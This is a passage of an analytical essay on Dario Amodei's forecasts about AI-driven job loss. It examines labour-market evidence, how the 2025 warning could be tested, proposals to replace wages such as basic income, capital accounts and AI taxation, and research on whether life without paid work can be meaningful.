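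Other explanations are possible. Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to a broad slowdown, because seasonal hiring of teenagers also weakened in sectors that AI has hardly touched. The fall in the Stanford data also begins when interest rates were rising fast and AI could do little office work unaided, so firms may have cut junior technical jobs for financial reasons. Still, new graduates are having a hard time. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

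McCrory also points to official projections of slower job growth through 2034 for customer support staff, technical writers and data entry workers. Such projections are weak evidence, though, because the government's earlier ones got the direction right but added little to simply extrapolating past trends, according to an Anthropic study of AI and jobs.

Workers' share of US income fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues must be using a different measure, since theirs starts at 60%. The share had been falling for decades before AI could have had much effect, so the new low is weak evidence about AI.

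### Has powerful AI arrived?

Most of the 2024 forecast concerns the time around or after the arrival of powerful AI, so a calm labour market in 2026 is evidence against it only if powerful AI already exists. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved mathematical theorems. In January he wrote that AI was beginning to make progress on unsolved maths problems and was improving at similar rates in biology, finance and physics. By November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he described AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

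But the definition also requires AI to outperform the most capable people at every kind of remote work. McCrory's July analysis suggests it could not yet do so. As Lichtenberg reported, McCrory called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and wrote that complex work still needed people to direct the systems and catch their errors. People who knew a field well also recovered better when the AI made mistakes.

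McCrory drew on 18 months of Anthropic's own research, much of it on how people use Claude. Such findings can go out of date quickly. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer.

On McCrory's evidence, powerful AI had not arrived by July 2026, although it may have come much closer since. The claim about the remaining 10% can already be tested, and the results so far mostly support it. Amodei's claims about the period after powerful AI are still untested.

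### What would settle the 2025 warning

The one-to-five-year window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. It should be counted from the original interview, because in January 2026 Amodei treated the forecast as one he had made in 2025. News reports can make the deadline seem to move, as when Puri (2026) published a similar warning on 25 November in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

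The warning has two parts, and one could come true without the other. Suppose a fifth of American knowledge jobs are entry-level. Half of those would be about 6% of all jobs. If nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from 4.2% to about 10%. Reaching 20% would require losses well beyond entry-level office work.

Unemployment above 10% before May 2030, with the largest increases in the occupations most exposed to AI, would strongly support Amodei's warning. A similar rise led by construction or retail would look more like an ordinary recession. If unemployment stayed near 5% and young people's employment in exposed occupations fell by much less than half, the warning would have failed, even though Amodei said only that this "could" happen. An agreed slowdown in AI development would make a failure harder to interpret, because he made the forecast without assuming one.

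McCrory's forecast can be checked sooner, in July 2027. Even if he is right, that won't settle the matter, because almost all of the difference between the mild and extreme outcomes in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios appears after 2027. Earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution. A prominent study cited in Anthropic's own labour-market research judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to moving abroad, but ten years later employment in most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

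To test the two readings of Amodei, economists would have to follow the people who lose their jobs. If most of them found decent work within a few years, the 2025 warning would have described a transition, as his defenders say. If they were still out of work in the mid-2030s while the economy grew quickly, the concern he raised in June 2026 about lasting job loss would have been the better forecast.

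## If paid work ends, where would income and meaning come from?

Amodei expects that in the long run AI will become so good and so cheap that most people can no longer live on wages. *Machines of Loving Grace* contains no plan for that world. It briefly lists four possibilities, but Amodei suspects the answer will be something stranger that nobody has yet described well.

### What could replace wages

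The most familiar possibility is a large universal basic income. The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of national output. Paying $5,000 a month, which is closer to a full-time wage, would take more than half. But if the economy grew by 10% a year for ten years, the larger payment would take about a fifth of output. A generous basic income is affordable if AI brings the growth Amodei expects, but probably not otherwise.

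Amodei thinks a basic income will be only a small part of the solution, but he doesn't explain why. One problem is that people would have no control over the income they depend on. They would own none of the machines that produce the wealth, and if a later government cut the payment, people without jobs couldn't go on strike in protest.

Amodei also imagines a capitalist economy of AI systems that give people huge amounts of resources. The systems would choose what to reward, using judgment ultimately derived from human values. He gives no examples, but they might pay someone to look after a neighbour or learn the cello. Unlike a basic income, this would let people earn something by their own efforts. But people disagree about what deserves a reward, and somebody would have to choose whose values the systems learn. Anyone the systems rated poorly would need a way to appeal.

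The idea also doesn't address who would own the AI systems. If companies own them, the profits belong to shareholders, who would have to give up or lose those profits before the systems could distribute anything. If nobody owns them, people would depend on the systems keeping the values they were given.

Amodei adds, without explaining the term, "Perhaps the economy runs on Whuffie points." The word comes from Cory Doctorow's science fiction novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003), in which technology has ended scarcity and death. Whuffie is a running score of how much people respect you, and anyone can look it up instantly. People gain it by doing things others admire and lose it by behaving badly. Nobody needs it for food, but it helps them get things that are still scarce, such as the best restaurant tables or a say in running the rides at Disney World.

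A currency like this could reward valuable work that markets ignore. It would also punish people for being unpopular, and the already famous would find it easiest to earn more. Doctorow later argued against the idea in *Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies* (2016). Whuffie also doesn't solve the problem of survival, because it works only if everyone is already fed and housed.

The last possibility is that people stay economically valuable in some way that the usual models leave out. Imas's relational sector is one candidate, but nobody can plan around uses for people that haven't been identified yet.

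Amodei admits that all these ideas have "tons of possible problems" and would need a lot of experimentation, which is a reasonable defence of their vagueness. But he doesn't say who would run the experiments or who could stop one that was going badly.

### Three earlier transitions

Amodei takes some comfort from history, writing that civilisation has already managed the moves from hunting and gathering to farming, then to feudalism, and then to industry. These transitions are less comforting given how long they took and who lost out.

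Farming took nearly 3,000 years to spread from Greece to Britain. In a 2022 study of the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues found that early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than their genes would predict, relative to the people before them. This suggests worse food or more disease. Feudalism is an odd example of success, since it tied many peasants to land that a lord controlled. A society in which a few people own the main productive resource and everyone else depends on them is close to what Amodei wants to avoid.

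Industrialization eventually made ordinary people much richer, but wages lagged behind output for decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Many workers died before wages caught up. Amodei expects AI to compress a century of progress into a decade, which would shorten the wait but leave much less time to build new institutions.

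Bargaining power is another difference, and it matters more than speed. Peasants and factory workers could bargain by withholding their labour because lords and factory owners needed it. In the long run that Amodei describes, people could not bargain this way because their labour would no longer be needed.

### His proposals in 2026

By 2026 Amodei had more specific suggestions, most of them for the period before paid work ends. In June he proposed wage insurance, which pays the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. A worker who went from $80,000 to $50,000 would receive $30,000. He also suggested tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. Both policies would make the economy somewhat less efficient, which he thinks is worth accepting. Neither would help someone no employer would hire at any wage.

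In January Amodei had suggested that companies enriched by AI might be able to pay their employees long after they stopped adding economic value. He said Anthropic was considering options for its own staff. Competition would make this difficult, because a rival without the extra payroll could charge less, and Amodei himself thinks that start-ups with few employees may replace many large firms. Young people who had never had a job would also have no employer to pay them.

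Amodei also wants rich people to give away more. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. Donors can act quickly, but they decide who gets help and for how long. Amodei agrees that private action won't be enough for a problem of this size.

Amodei's main answer is progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". In June he added that taxes on companies or capital gains could fund a basic income. Another option he gave was universal capital accounts, which give people their own investments. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, these accounts are Anthropic's main proposal if the disruption is milder.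 Children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs would share in the growth of AI and could draw on the money while changing careers.

Anthropic is less definite about how to respond to mass unemployment. Its list of possible taxes includes consumption taxes and levies on AI use, but the company says it isn't ready to recommend specific policies for the worst case, according to Gizmodo's *What happens if AI causes 25% unemployment*. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that the company has committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effect on jobs and the economy, including trials of promising policies.

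A tax on AI companies alone would provide little income per person. Amodei imagines AI, chip and related companies taking in about $3 trillion a year. If the US government took all of it and divided it among American adults, each would receive about $11,000, but the companies would have nothing left to run their data centres. A tax of 10% of that revenue would provide about $1,100 each. Many of the gains from AI would go to the firms that use it and to their customers, so the government would have to tax those gains as well.

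Job losses would also shrink the tax revenue that governments rely on. Payroll taxes alone bring in about a third of US federal revenue. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine how different combinations of faster growth, job displacement and a larger share of income going to capital would affect the federal debt.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that governments could turn to taxing consumption as wages decline. This works as long as people do most of the consuming. If AI systems produce most of the value and use most of the resources, perhaps to build more AI, governments would have to tax the systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since taking too much early leaves less to grow. In Amodei's economy of AI systems, governments would face this choice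 between paying people now and paying them more later.

### Who would make the owners share?

Each of these taxes needs a government willing to impose it. Amodei worries that democracy's unwritten bargain could fail once the economy no longer needs the population as a whole. A few very rich people might then control policy. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 2% of US output, or about $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk had already passed this, with about $700 billion. Amodei thinks AI could create fortunes of several trillion dollars.

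*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that once AI can replace labour, states and companies will lose their incentive to care about people, and that radical measures to equalise wealth are unlikely.

Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments spend a great deal on them because they vote. But workers support pensions partly because they expect to need them oneday, and the owners of AI would not expect to need such support. Oil states may be a closer comparison. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Many governments that became rich from oil without strong institutions have shared much less.

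This makes timing important, because people who already own part of the AI economy are harder to ignore than people who have to ask for a share after losing their bargaining power. Anthropic's *Economic Research* lists building workers' stakes in AI-driven growth before disruption arrives as one of its priorities. Huamani also reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public an ownership stake in AI companies through a wealth fund. Such a fund addresses ownership better than a basic income does, but voters would still have to stop politicians from raiding it.

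### The argument about meaning

In 2024 Amodei thought that the economic problem was harder than the problem of meaning. In June 2026 he called meaning and purpose "ultimately more important". These views are compatible, and he remained very optimistic about meaning. His argument in the 2024 essay has four premises:

1. Hardly anyone is the world's best at anything, and most people seem untroubled by that.
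2. People enjoy many activities that produce no economic value. His own examples are video games, swimming, walking outside and talking to friends.
3. Meaning comes mostly from human relationships and connection.
4. People will still be able to spend years on very difficult projects, with the accomplishment and competition that these bring.

Amodei concludes that it doesn't matter very much whether an AI could do a task better or whether anyone will pay for it. In June he pointed out that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountain climbing, and that others revere them for it, although machines can do all of these better.

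The premises show that life without economically useful work can be meaningful, but not that most people would find it so. Amodei comes closer to this question in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he lists threats to human purpose among the risks of AI. He writes that "we simply need to break the link" between producing economic value and self-worth, but adds that society might handle the change badly. "Simply" is optimistic, since many people have built their whole adult lives around that link. Amodei also worries that AI could tell people what to do at every moment, giving them a good life without freedom or pride in what they achieve.

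Amodei has apparently also held a bleaker view of leisure. Wilkins (2026), in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amodei, before he left OpenAI in 2020, defended immersive video games as an answer to unrest over lost jobs. That answer aims to keep people quiet, which is a much lower standard than the one in his essays. It isn't clear whether he still supports it.

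### Being needed

Amodei's first premise explains why a nurse doesn't mind being far from the best in the world, but not how she would feel if her patients no longer needed her. Today she knows they would be worse off if she stayed at home. Amodei acknowledges this gap when he says that people can still contribute through comparative advantage today and may find meaning in it, but he answers that relationships matter more.

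The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, takes the loss more seriously. He thinks that meeting other people's important needs is good in itself and makes the helper's own life go better, so a world in which machines meet all those needs would lose something valuable. But he denies that it would be worse overall. He writes that it would be a strange kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it removes your chance to be a hero. He compares the loss to that of the dying dialects of an Italian valley, where people can reasonably grieve for the old way of life without wanting to return to its poverty.

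Better machines could threaten even the meaning people find in relationships. Lederman discusses a scenario from Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* in which a robot is more patient with a child than any parent could be, so a loving parent ought to step aside. Lederman replies that much everyday care concerns small needs, and that the value of helping each other may outweigh the drawback of doing it less well. This seems right for people who are close, because a child who wants her father doesn't want the most skilled carer. The reply is less help to someone whose closest relationships are with colleagues.

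### Hobbies, discovery and understanding

Amodei plays video games and bikes up mountains in the time left over from running a large company. His enjoyment of these hobbies doesn't show that he would be happy if they also filled his working hours. A hobby may be enjoyable partly because it is a break from something else, and a job also provides a routine, companionship and a reason to get up.

His fourth premise is the best reply, because it concerns demanding projects rather than pastimes. Lederman draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who thought people could find purpose in "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Suits called these games, but Lederman prefers "artificial projects", since they include expeditions to the South Pole as well as chess. Many people already train for marathons that nobody needs them to run. Lederman also points out how bad most jobs are. In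 2021 a former factory worker in Sichuan, Luo Huazhang, wrote a post in praise of "lying flat", or doing as little as possible, which became popular with overworked young people across China. Someone leaving a job like his has less meaning to replace than a surgeon does.

Scientific discovery is harder to turn into a hobby. A mathematician can enjoy proving a theorem that a machine has already proved, but can't be the first to prove it. Lederman concludes that this wouldn't be an irreparable loss, because what matters about a discovery is what comes of it. If we learned that aliens had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life.

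The example shows that a discovery doesn't have to be first to matter, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about AI. The aliens kept their penicillin to themselves, so Fleming still saved lives. If AI had already put the drug in every pharmacy, his work would have saved nobody. He would still have had the pleasure and understanding that came with finding it, which are real but smaller goods.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that replied to Amodei's 2024 essay, raises the concern that people would become passive spectators of progress made by machines. Most people are already spectators of science, but Lederman suggests this could feel different. He understands enough of what others are doing to feel part of a shared human effort, and he doubts that he would understand a superintelligence's work at all. Better explanations from AI might help, but Amodei's premises about hobbies and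 friends don't address the loss of that feeling.

### Evidence on work and well-being

The best evidence that work offers more than income comes from an experiment in a Rohingya refugee camp in Bangladesh. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and co-authors randomly divided 745 refugees into three groups. One group did paid work for about two months, another received the same amount of money without working, and a control group got neither the job nor the equivalent cash. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone. When offered the chance, 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay.

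This counts against the idea that a basic income would be enough. Most people in the camps had no regular job, so the benefit can't come only from escaping the embarrassment of unemployment when everyone else is working. But the refugees' willingness to work for nothing also partly supports Amodei, because it suggests that unpaid activity can be worth doing. The refugees were poor, confined and often traumatised, with few other ways to fill the day. People in a rich and free society would have many more options, so the effect of work might be much smaller there.

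Research on retirement is more encouraging. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a German survey that follows the same people from year to year. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but became considerably more satisfied when they retired, although they still weren't working. The economists argue that this is because society expects unemployed people to work but doesn't expect it of pensioners. If they are right, much of the harm of unemployment comes from the link between paid work and social worth, which Amodei wants to break.

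*The dystopian fantasy of uselessness*, in the Financial Times, similarly notes that older people, who are more likely to be retired, report the highest happiness of any age group in many wealthy countries. Such comparisons are weaker evidence, because getting older changes much more than whether someone works. Pensioners can also feel that they have earned their rest after decades of work, which a 20-year-old who had never been needed for anything could not. No study of retirement can show how a whole generation of such people would feel.

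A few hours of work a week may provide most of the mental health benefit of a job. In *A shorter working week for everyone* (2019), Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues studied more than 70,000 people in Britain and found that those who moved from no job to one of up to eight hours a week had about a 30% lower risk of mental health problems. Longer hours brought no clear further improvement. People whose health is improving may be more likely to take a job, so some of the difference may not be due to the work. Still, the finding suggests that sharing out the remaining work could be better than letting a few people do all of it.

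A job guarantee complicates Amodei's view that policy can't directly address meaning and can only buy time. Daniel Susskind's *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) contrasts a basic income, which replaces only the lost pay, with a job guarantee, which also protects work as a source of meaning. Choosing between them means taking a position on how important work is to a good life, and Susskind sees this as a challenge to the liberal principle that the state should stay neutral on such questions. However, people may not feel needed in a guaranteed job that exists only to keep them busy. A guarantee would work best for jobs such as visiting lonely people, who may want a human visitor.
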